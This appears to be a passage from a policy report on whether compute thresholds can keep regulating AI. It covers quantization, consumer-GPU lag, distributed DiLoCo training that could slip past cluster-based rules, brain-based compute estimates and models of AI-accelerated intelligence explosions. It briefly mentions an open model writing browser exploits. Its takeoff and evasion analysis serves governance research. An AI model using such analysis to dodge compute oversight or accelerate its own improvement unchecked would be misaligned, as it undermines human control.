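A quantized model often generates longer reasoning before it answers, which can cancel the gain in speed. In the larger Qwen3 model, GPTQ and AWQ lengthened the reasoning by 4% to 14% at 4 bits and by 19% to 33% at 3 bits. With 3-bit AWQ, the smaller model generated almost four times as much as it did before quantization. On one benchmark, the smaller model took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits, even though it generated each token faster at 4 bits.

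Lotfi and colleagues examined the extra text and found that, with 3-bit AWQ, 52% of the smallest model's wrong answers on the mathematics problems came after it had already reached the right answer and abandoned it. When they made words such as "wait" and "but" slightly less likely, the reasoning became 12% to 23% shorter on average, and accuracy was mostly preserved. Some of the measured loss is therefore easy to repair without training.

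### Quantized models on long tasks

An agent that works for an hour is a harder test of quantization than a mathematics question, because each step depends on the earlier ones. The evidence so far suggests that agents lose little accuracy at 4 bits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports no statistically significant loss of accuracy in agents that write Python programs and test them, though quantization did change how some of them worked. Devstral tried to use its testing tool on 42% of problems at 16 bits and 21% to 27% at 4 bits. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) also found no measurable difference between 16 and 4 bits for small models, and its best configurations ran on a single 24 GB card.

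*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a less favourable result from Dong and colleagues, who studied twelve kinds of agent task. Quantizing to 4 bits reduced performance by 1% to 3% on workflow planning and tool use, but by 10% to 15% on realistic applications.

Below 3 bits, crude quantization methods break small models. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), plain rounding left three models with up to 4 billion parameters unable to solve any problems on five mathematics and coding benchmarks. Retraining restored their short answers much better than their long derivations. *Right On Q* (2026) describes a way to recover more of the long reasoning by training the quantized model on text it generated itself. This gives the model practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which it would not get from training only on correct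 reference answers.

The best result so far for long tasks comes from *NariQ* (Kim, 2026), which compressed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Many methods choose how to round by checking the effect on short pieces of web text. Kim instead used sessions in which the full-precision model worked as a software agent, counted only errors in the tokens the model wrote, and gave more bits to the parts where errors did the most harm. One of the tests, DeepSWE, has 113 software tasks that each take an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes.

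| Bits per weight | File size | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal Bench score | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.6 GB | 44 | 62.6% | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 47 | 63.8% | 98.3% |
| 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 46 | 60.2% | 96.5% |
| 2.0 | 6.8 GB | 33 | 52.4% | 86.0% |

The 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit versions matched the original within the margin of error, but the 2.0-bit version was clearly worse. Kim tested the method on only one model, with one attempt at each DeepSWE task, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well on a model with a trillion parameters. If it does, such a model would take 313 GB at 2.5 bits, so five H100s could hold it with room for working memory.

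Short tests can miss the damage that quantization does to agents. Kim compares NariQ with another 3-bit version of the same model. That other version scored within a point of the original on the AIME mathematics contest but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. To find out whether a dangerous skill survives compression, a regulator would have to test that skill in the compressed model.

### How long the frontier takes to reach one graphics card

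Epoch AI measured this lag in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, published in August 2025. It calculated the largest model that a top gaming card could hold. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, has 32 GB of memory. That fits a model of at most about 40 billion parameters, with weights stored at about 4 bits each, a cache for 8,000 tokens and some overhead. Epoch AI then compared the best open-weight models under that limit with the best models of any kind.

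| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond. Seven months later, LG released EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 74% and was small enough to fit on the card. By then the best closed model had reached 87%.

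The true lag for useful work is probably nearer the top of the range. Epoch AI points out that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, and the measure based on users' preferences gave the longest lag. The 8,000-token cache is also small for current models. Epoch AI estimates that an answer of 20,000 tokens would need about 15 GiB of cache. By its formula, the largest model that fits would then drop to about 25 billion parameters. Agents on DeepSWE work with a median of 92,000 tokens, although newer models often have more compact caches.

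Epoch AI lists no update to this estimate among its studies of open models. Newer evidence suggests that small models have kept improving quickly. According to the Hugging Face article, the best model that fits on a 128 GB MacBook Pro scored 10 points on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. Qwen3.6-27B, with only 27 billion parameters, scored 46. Those scores come from full-precision versions running in data centres, and the article estimates that a 4-bit copy would score 1 to 3 points lower. The article doesn't compare models that fit on the laptop with the best closed models, so it can't be used to update the lag.

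The lag could shorten if 2.5-bit quantization works on other models, because a 32 GB card could then hold about 70 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. But the best open-weight models have grown much faster than the memory on consumer cards, which tends to lengthen the lag. Kimi K3 has 70 times as many parameters as a 32 GB card could hold in 2025. An ordinary card can't provide the abilities of a model that large until a developer reproduces them in a smaller one, mostly through better data and distillation.

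It seems reasonable to plan for a lag of about a year between a lab releasing a capability and that capability running on a single consumer GPU. Open-weight models of any size usually match the capability sooner, within four to seven months. From then until it fits on a consumer GPU, running it takes a server or a small cluster, which many companies own and almost anyone can rent.

### Running one copy or thousands

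A machine can run a model only if the model fits in its memory. How fast the model runs depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. To produce one token, the chips have to read every active parameter, and for a single user this takes far longer than the arithmetic. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6 TB model on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips use only about 0.2% of their computing power.

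This gives a simple upper limit for one copy:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A MacBook Pro with a memory bandwidth of 546 GB per second, running a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with every parameter active, has to read about 40 GB for each token. This limits it to 546 / 40 = 13.7 tokens per second, or about 10 English words at three-quarters of a word per token. The Hugging Face article reports real speeds of 8 to 12 tokens, or 6 to 9 words, per second. That is fast enough for someone to read along, but an agent that needs a million tokens for a task would take about 23 to 35 hours.

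A data centre can generate much more text by serving many requests together. The chips read a block of weights once and use it for every waiting request, so the requests share the time spent reading. Suppose an eight-H100 server runs a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, with 120 GB free for working memory, and each agent needs 5 GB. The server can run 24 agents at once. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 TB per second, so reading the chips' entire memory takes about 24 milliseconds. Even if the server had to do that for each round of tokens, with one token per agent, each agent could receive up to about 42 tokens, or 31 words, per second. Real servers would be somewhat slower because the chips also have to exchange results.

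On these assumptions, running 1,200 agents, the number METR counted in the July break-in at Hugging Face, would take 50 servers with 400 chips in total. The chips would rent for $720 an hour and draw about 280 kilowatts at Nvidia's rated 700 watts each. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, large enough to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a month, could run 300,000 agents, and its chips alone would draw 70 megawatts. The organisation that trains a frontier model can therefore run far more agents than anyone with a few servers.

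How much protection this gives depends on the danger. Some harmful work needs few copies of a model. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per exploit. At the rental price given earlier, $1,000 pays for an eight-chip server for nearly three days. An operation that depends on thousands of agents running for months, such as automated AI research, needs far more hardware, plus chips for its experiments.

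A thousand scattered gaming cards can each run a separate copy of a small model and work on their own task. Splitting one large model across them is much less practical, because every token has to pass through all the model's layers in order. If the layers are spread across ten machines and each handover takes 20 milliseconds, the model can produce at most five tokens per second for one user.

Delays limit speed even inside a data centre. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between speed and cost for large-scale serving. According to Epoch AI's summary, the speed for one user falls with the square root of the number of parameters and rises with only the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed would take eight times the bandwidth.

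Engineers are still raising these limits. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes software that runs a 744-billion-parameter model on a single B200 server at up to 500 tokens per second for one user. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its AI computing capacity grew 2.6×. A rule that rates a site only by its FLOP per second would increasingly underestimate how many agents the site can run.

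### Training across distant sites

Ordinary large-scale training needs fast connections because the chips have to combine their results after every step. In the standard method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to calculate how the weights should change. The groups then average their changes before the next step begins. A training run has many thousands of steps, so slow links between distant sites would leave the chips idle most of the time.

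DiLoCo, a family of methods from Google DeepMind, lets the groups agree less often. Each site starts with the same weights, θ_old, and trains alone on its own data for H steps. The sites then share only how far their weights have moved:

change = average over sites of (θ_old − θ_site)

A second optimiser treats this average as a single training signal and updates the shared weights with it. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which works much better than simply averaging the sites' weights. Total traffic falls by a factor of H.

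The sites still have to send the whole model at once every H steps, so the peak load on the connection stays high. Streaming DiLoCo lowers this peak by dividing the weights into fragments and sending them at different times while training continues. But the sites must still keep pace with one another, and a failure at one can stop them all.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. Each site sends fragments to a central program, which waits briefly, then combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later. In the paper's experiments, each of 24 fragments was sent once every 24 steps, and the method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

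The decoupled system produced models about as good as those from ordinary training. With eight groups of chips, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks and 58.8% on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, the decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop and restore failed chips. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

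These training runs were small by frontier standards. The 5-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 5 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest model had 9 billion parameters but was trained on only 141 billion tokens, for about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. A hundred H100s in one room could complete the 5-billion-parameter run in nine days.

Public projects have trained models over the open internet. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A run with ten times as much compute would still use less than 1/150 of the threshold in the American state laws.

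Larger models need more memory at every site, because DiLoCo divides the data among the sites but gives each one the whole model. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, since the chips also store gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need about 16 TB, or at least 200 H100s, at every site, which rules out gaming cards and ordinary offices. Barnett therefore mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible response.

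The other problem is the connection between sites. At 16 bits each, the weights of a trillion-parameter model come to 2 TB. On DeepMind's schedule, a site shares updates to all the weights every 24 steps, which averages 83 GB per step in each direction. If a step takes ten seconds, that requires about 67 gigabits per second each way. A large company can arrange that between data centres, but a one-gigabit line is far too slow. Sharing updates every 1,600 steps would reduce the traffic to about one gigabit per second, but nobody has shown that a frontier model would still train well that way.

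Reinforcement learning is probably easier to spread out. Much of the compute goes into generating attempts at problems, which separate machines can do as long as they regularly receive the latest weights. These machines only run the model, so they need much less memory than machines that train it. As developers shift more of their compute to reinforcement learning, the share of a training run that can happen on dispersed hardware should grow.

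Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned that training across multiple sites would strain rules based on compute. Its main example was a requirement for cloud companies to check customers who rent enough compute for a very large run, since each company might see only part of the run. It also listed reasons for doubt, including frequent hardware failures and the difficulty of combining different kinds of chip. DeepMind has since dealt with both problems in small-scale experiments. These combined two generations of Google's chips without losing quality, but did not combine data centres owned by different companies.

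A threshold on total training compute, like those now in law, applies equally whether a developer uses one site or ten. A rule based on the size of a single cluster, like the reporting duty in President Biden's revoked order, would have to add the sites together to cover the same hardware. With low-communication training, eight sites with 12,500 H100s each could do roughly the work of a 100,000-chip cluster. Each site would still be large, and its chips would draw almost 9 megawatts.

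## Is there a floor below which the requirement cannot fall?

Nobody has found a floor that would keep large clusters necessary. The best-known estimate, based on the human brain, is that a machine could learn what a person learns with about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and it is not a lower bound on the compute needed.

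If a dangerous capability always took thousands of chips, the compute requirement would eventually stop falling, and regulators could keep looking for clusters of that size. If one gaming card were enough, no control based on clusters would work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can learn any intellectual work a person can. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* describes the problem as finding a safe line somewhere between a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, and the ten largest supercomputers.

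### The estimate from the brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One of them counts the signals, called spikes, that pass through the connections between neurons, called synapses:

FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike gives an estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for the brain. According to a summary published by Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain.

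Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP by age thirty. The table compares these figures with an RTX 5090 gaming card, which peaks at roughly 10^14 FLOP per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and with H100s running at 40% of their peak.

| Estimate | Running the brain (FLOP per second) | RTX 5090s with that peak speed | Thirty years of learning | H100s to do it in a month |
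|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^13 | A tenth of one | 10^22 FLOP | 10 |
| Central | 10^15 | 10 | 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 |
| High | 10^17 | 1,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 |

On the central estimate, a single H100 can do arithmetic fast enough to run a human-level mind, but one gaming card running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 800 years to train it. A thousand H100s could train it in a month for about $1.25 million.

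Developers began training models with more than 10^24 FLOP years ago. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022, and DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. If the central estimate is right, either today's methods use compute less efficiently than the brain does, or some of the brain's ability comes from a source the estimate doesn't count.

Memory traffic may also be a better thing to count than arithmetic. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a 30-year upbringing takes 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP and about as many bytes of memory traffic, because a synapse both stores information and computes with it. At the H100's 3.35 TB per second, one chip would take about 9,500 years to move 10^24 bytes, compared with 79 years for the arithmetic. Developers avoid much of this traffic by processing many examples together, which a brain living one life can't do.

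A comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) raises a related objection. Graphics cards reach their rated speed only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but most synapses are idle at any moment, so a card imitating the brain directly would run far below its peak speed.

### Does the brain set a limit?

Much of what looks like fast learning in people is prior knowledge, some of it inherited through evolution and the rest picked up since birth. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (Knoche, 2026) describes an experiment in which people finished a simple platform game in less than two minutes. When the researchers disguised the ladders, enemies and other familiar objects, people took more than 20 minutes.

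What humans inherit from evolution has to be compact. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or 750 MB at two bits each, and only part of it concerns the brain. That is too little to hold an adult's knowledge but plenty for a good learning algorithm and a set of drives such as curiosity. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find these, and AI developers might need a great deal of compute to find equivalents. But the search would only have to succeed once, and anyone who then learned the method would need only enough compute for the training run. Evolution's contribution may therefore delay the fall in the compute requirement without setting a floor under it.

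Carlsmith's 10^15 is also an estimate of the compute needed to perform tasks, and multiplying it by a lifetime assumes that a machine would need no more compute to learn than a child does. Byrnes estimates that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times the compute of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, Byrnes cites an estimated ratio of several hundred million. If the human ratio applied and one card could run an AGI, 240 cards could train one in a month, provided the work could be split among them. If the AI ratio applied, few organisations could train an AGI, though many could run a stolen copy.

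The brain shows that a physical system can do what a brain does with about 10^24 FLOP. Engineers could need more than that, because they may not find a method as efficient, but they could also need less. Knoche points out that because lifespans are short, evolution favoured a huge network (about 150 trillion synapses) trained on little data, which is an inefficient use of a fixed amount of compute. A designer with unlimited data could train a smaller network on more data, and might then need less compute.

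Evolution also never selected for science or programming, and a machine built for one job can be much smaller than a brain. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, observed in 2018 that a program can beat any human at chess with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes roughly estimates that such a program needs fewer than 50 million parameters and that a honey bee has about a billion synapses. The human brain is surely better suited to science than to chess, but nobody knows by how much. At the far extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI running on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after centuries of work.

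### Byrnes's low-compute scenario

Most people who expect very low requirements expect a new kind of algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that human-level AGI will need about "one consumer gaming GPU", even for training from scratch. Byrnes expects researchers to discover a learning algorithm like that of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex is fairly uniform, and its one basic design can learn anything from farming to rocketry. Such an algorithm would need at least a thousand times less training compute than language models used in 2022. That means about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 20 H100s could perform in a month.

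In practice, Byrnes expects developers to use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks, or roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford that. In Byrnes's view, knowing the location of every giant data centre would help a government only marginally. Byrnes thinks the discovery is probably 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes argues for such a low figure in the 2023 essay. He takes the lower end of Carlsmith's ranges and arrives at 10^14 FLOP per second as a conservative upper limit, because he thinks imitating neurons takes far more computation than running the algorithm they implement. He compares this with emulating a Super Nintendo, a console from 1990. A nearly perfect emulator struggled to run at full speed on a PC with a clock speed a thousand times the console's, but PCs from the 1990s could run rougher emulators that played the same games.

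Memory is a weaker point. At one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses would fill more than 3,000 gaming cards with 32 GB each. Byrnes argues that the brain uses many synapses for each bit it learns, and first put an adult's stored knowledge at no more than about 10 GB. Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 GB, too much for one card, after a reader pointed to people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes still gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level AGI once developers have spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

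Knoche replies most directly, arguing that most of the known ways to learn more from each example use extra compute. For example, an AI can practise inside a learned simulation of its world or generate new training documents from old ones. So although people learn from far less data than AI does, which seems to suggest that a much better algorithm exists, Knoche thinks training an AGI will probably take at least a thousand times the compute of the best consumer card, and that controls on training compute are unlikely to become irrelevant. Knoche is much less confident about the compute needed to run an AGI, and thinks a finished one might fit on a single card.

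Byrnes answered that the low estimate rests mainly on how much computing the brain does, and only slightly on how little data it needs. Byrnes added that people born deaf and blind are about as capable as everyone else, although they miss more than 99% of the usual sensory data. That weakens any explanation of human intelligence that relies on the amount people see and hear. Knoche's reply shows that familiar techniques won't make training possible on a gaming card, but it can't rule out an unfamiliar one. Knoche also describes a pretraining trick that saved both data and compute, though it sped up training by only about 1.5×.

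In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that an efficient algorithm may exist but argues that an inefficient version would come first. That version would perhaps need a thousand times as much compute as the brain, and developers with large clusters could supply enough to make it work. Greenblatt expects a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If so, regulators watching clusters would see the first dangerous system but could still miss later ones.

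Byrnes expects the new algorithm to go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, and possibly in no time at all. In support, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that it usually takes researchers fairly little time to get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows. Small groups can also afford to experiment at this scale. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a human lifetime's compute, put at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 in 2030.

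Greenblatt's order of events seems more likely, because the companies with the largest clusters could adopt a promising method as soon as they heard of it. Byrnes's scenario also depends on language models never reaching AGI, a belief that Byrnes states but doesn't defend in the 2025 essay. Byrnes's test for AGI is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

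### How much knowledge fits in a small model

Language models have one measurable limit, which is how much factual information their parameters can store. Two studies that Li (2026) cites in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* put this capacity at about 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters could hold roughly 7 to 12 GB of facts. A university's founding year takes about 9 bits if it could be any of the last 500 years, so the model has room for at least six billion such dates. In practice it would store far fewer, because it also needs parameters for language and reasoning, and training text mentions most obscure facts only a few times. Another study estimates that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

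This limits how small a model can be, but it hardly limits how far training compute can fall. According to Li, the number of facts a mixture-of-experts model stores correlates more closely with its total parameters than with the parameters it uses for each token, and training compute depends on the latter. A developer can therefore build a model that stores more facts without adding much training compute, as long as the chips have enough memory.

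A model can also look facts up. Li cites evidence that search finds obscure facts that a model fails to recall, and Knoche notes that large models can use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. A small model with a search tool still needs enough knowledge to choose what to search for and enough skill to use the results. That may be enough for writing software exploits, which depends heavily on method and public documentation. Search may help less with laboratory work, because a model can't look up a missing detail unless it recognizes the gap.

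### The densing law

Skill seems to compress much better than knowledge. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The paper found that the highest density was rising exponentially, and Li gives the doubling time as about 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about 11× a year.

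The paper expects the trend to last "for a considerable period" but gives little reason beyond the great potential of language models. It also acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability, so its density estimates depend on the benchmarks used. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That is a tenfold reduction in parameters over three years, but if density doubled every 3.5 months, the reduction would be more than a thousandfold.

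Li tested whether the law applies to facts, using 1,400 questions that a model can answer only by recall. They range from common knowledge to the research of little-known computer scientists. If the law held for facts, scores for models of the same size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, the gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Newer small models reason better than older ones, but they don't recall obscure facts any better.

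The densing law is less alarming for a compute threshold than it sounds, because it measures parameters, not training compute. A model with a tenth as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, takes the same compute to train. Many small models also learn from larger ones. The law is better evidence that models with dangerous skills will run on cheap hardware than that developers can train them on it, especially since better algorithms have so far saved much less compute in small training runs than in large ones.

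### Four orders of magnitude

The brain-based estimates for training an AGI range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, or four orders of magnitude, and Byrnes's own scenario falls slightly below that range. Over a month of training, the high estimate would require 100,000 H100s, while the low one would require only ten, which could fit in an office. Today's thresholds would still be at roughly the right level if the high estimate were correct. Estimates for running an AGI are just as uncertain, ranging from a tenth of a gaming card to a thousand cards.

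Reaching the low estimate for training would require an algorithm that nobody has, and current methods show little sign of leading to one. But even a floor at the central estimate, about 10^24 FLOP, would be too low for most controls on clusters to work. A thousand H100s could perform that much computation in about a month. They draw about 700 kilowatts, and many companies could afford to rent them for that long. If the compute requirement falls 10× a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would reach that floor in two years.

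## Could a takeoff compress years of efficiency gains into weeks?

It could. If AI made research on algorithms ten times faster, a tenfold fall in the compute requirement would take about five weeks instead of about a year. In the most recent model, the odds that research would then keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips are about even. Evidence from 2026 suggests a much smaller speed-up so far, probably about twofold at most, and some of that may come from bigger clusters.

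### A model of runaway research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research group Forethought, examine a feedback loop between AI and the research that improves it. A simple version needs only two quantities. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much capability a given number of chips can produce, and let I be all the research done so far. Then assume

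S = I^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. If r is 2, doubling total research makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, doubling total research makes the software only 41% better, because researchers have already found the easy improvements.

Once AI can do all of the research, the pace of research depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run and how good they are. Both rise with S, so with a fixed number of chips

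dI/dt = k × S = k × I^r

where k is a constant. If r is exactly 1, software improves exponentially, at a steady percentage rate. If r is below 1, each doubling of S takes longer than the one before, and the takeoff fizzles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and S reaches infinity on a definite date. Real software can't do that, so the model must fail at some point, but it might hold for many doublings first.

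The pace of progress changes gradually when r is near 1. Each doubling of S multiplies the pace by 2^(1 − 1/r), so progress gets 12% faster with each doubling at r = 1.2 and 16% slower at r = 0.8.

The model has no term for the compute experiments use or the time it takes to train a new model. It also assumes that AI can do every part of the research, that r never changes and that software can improve without limit.

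### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r from past progress:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

For example, if efficiency triples in a year in which research input doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. Eth and Davidson collected data on software progress in several areas of computer science and used the number of human researchers as a proxy for input. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. That puts r above 1, so their model predicts an explosion. They think the first AI systems able to automate all of AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months.

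*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) charts how large and fast the gains could be. The curves rise slowly if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, they rise steeply five to eight months after AI takes over the research, on an axis that extends past a millionfold improvement.

Nobody knows where software would reach its limit. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses an extreme estimate in which the ideal learner has a honeybee-sized brain and learns for a million years. James Tillman, a Forethought researcher, doubts this estimate because it rests on Chinchilla scaling.

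A newer model gives less confident results. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli separates two ways AI progress helps AI research. More capable AI can take over a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI does more work per chip on the tasks it already handles. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is "on the knife-edge". An explosion occurred in 49% of the model's simulations.

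The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, far more than any other input. This rate is closely related to how fast the compute requirement falls each year, so measuring that fall better would help settle both how long a threshold stays useful in normal times and whether a takeoff is likely.

### From faster research to a lower compute requirement

The earlier formula for how long the compute requirement takes to fall by a factor of F needs one more term. If the requirement normally falls by a factor of g each year and AI makes research a times faster, the time is

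t = ln F / (a ln g) years

| Normal fall per year | Tenfold fall, no speed-up | Tenfold fall, research 2× faster | Tenfold fall, research 10× faster | Thousandfold fall, research 10× faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 1 year | 11 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 10× | 1 year | 6 months | 5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 60× | 7 months | 3 months | 3 weeks | 9 weeks |

At the planning figure of 10× a year, the compute required falls a thousandfold in three years. If efficiency improved ten times faster, the same fall would take about four months, after which a hundred H100s could do work that had previously required 100,000.

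The bottom row is the least plausible because part of the 60× figure comes from distillation. Faster research wouldn't necessarily speed up distillation, especially if the leading lab stopped selling access to its best models.

The formula assumes a constant speed-up, whereas in the feedback model the speed-up itself changes as software improves. If it starts at a, the time becomes

t = (1 − F^(−b)) / (b × a × ln g) years, with b = 1 − 1/r

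The next table uses a starting speed-up of 10 and a normal rate of 10× a year.

| r | Tenfold fall | Thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 weeks | 42 weeks |
| 1 | 5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 1.2 | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 2 | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |

If a takeoff starts with a tenfold speed-up, compute requirements would fall tenfold in seven weeks even if progress then slowed. That would be enough to take a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. So for the first tenfold fall, it hardly matters whether r is above 1, the focus of much of the debate about a software intelligence explosion. The value of r matters much more for a thousandfold fall, which could take anything from one month to ten. A regulator should therefore worry about a large initial speed-up whether or not it leads to an explosion.

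### Experiments need compute

An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until someone tests it, and testing requires chips. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive process of exploration. Before that run, a company uses compute to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models it never releases.

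To see how much this could slow a takeoff, suppose that research depends equally on AI labour L and on the compute available for experiments, E:

dI/dt = k × √(L × E)

If better software multiplies AI labour by 100 but the lab has no additional chips for experiments, research becomes only 10 times faster. AI labour (L) rises with the level of software (S) but compute for experiments (E) doesn't, so the pace of research rises with the square root of S. Research then keeps accelerating only if r is above 2, which is a much harder condition to meet.

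Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a tenfold gain in efficiency lets the lab run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips, E in effect rises along with S, and r again only has to be above 1. This is reasonable when researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed capability, since such a model takes less and less compute to train. It doesn't work when they have to test an idea at the scale of the latest frontier run, because better algorithms don't reduce the compute used by a test that has to be run at, say, 10^25 FLOP.

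Compute also complicates the historical estimates of r, because an estimate based only on headcount can be far too high for a takeoff in which the stock of chips stays fixed. As an illustration, suppose efficiency triples in a year and the number of researchers grows by a factor of 1.5. Counting only researchers gives r = ln 3 / ln 1.5 = 2.7. But labs have been buying chips much faster than they have been hiring. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. If experiment compute grew fourfold and counted equally with labour, research input would have grown by a factor of √(1.5 × 4) = 2.4, and r would be only 1.2.

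AI researchers would also compete with their own experiments for chips. By the earlier calculation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could run about 300,000 agents if it did nothing else. If the lab gave half the cluster to experiments, it could run 150,000 agents, each with a third of a chip to experiment on. Over a month, each agent's share would be about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/300,000 of the compute for a frontier training run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The agents could pool their shares to run bigger experiments, but then they could test far fewer ideas. Beyond some point, the lab would gain more by making its AI researchers better at choosing experiments than by adding more of them.

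### New models take time to train

In a takeoff, a lab would use its best AI to find better algorithms, train a new model with them, and then use that model for further research. Each cycle can't be shorter than the time the lab needs to train and deploy a model, however clever the AI is. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100s.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time it takes to go round the loop once. Ord shows that progress can head for infinity on a definite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Progress can still be faster than exponential without heading for infinity on a definite date, and Ord argues that economists' models have neglected this possibility.

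Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if they shorten rapidly enough. If the first takes eight weeks and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into 8 + 4 + 2 + … = 16 weeks. If the second instead takes a half of eight weeks, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, their total length has no upper bound, so there is no date at which progress would become infinite. The lab would finish the hundredth generation after about 41 weeks.

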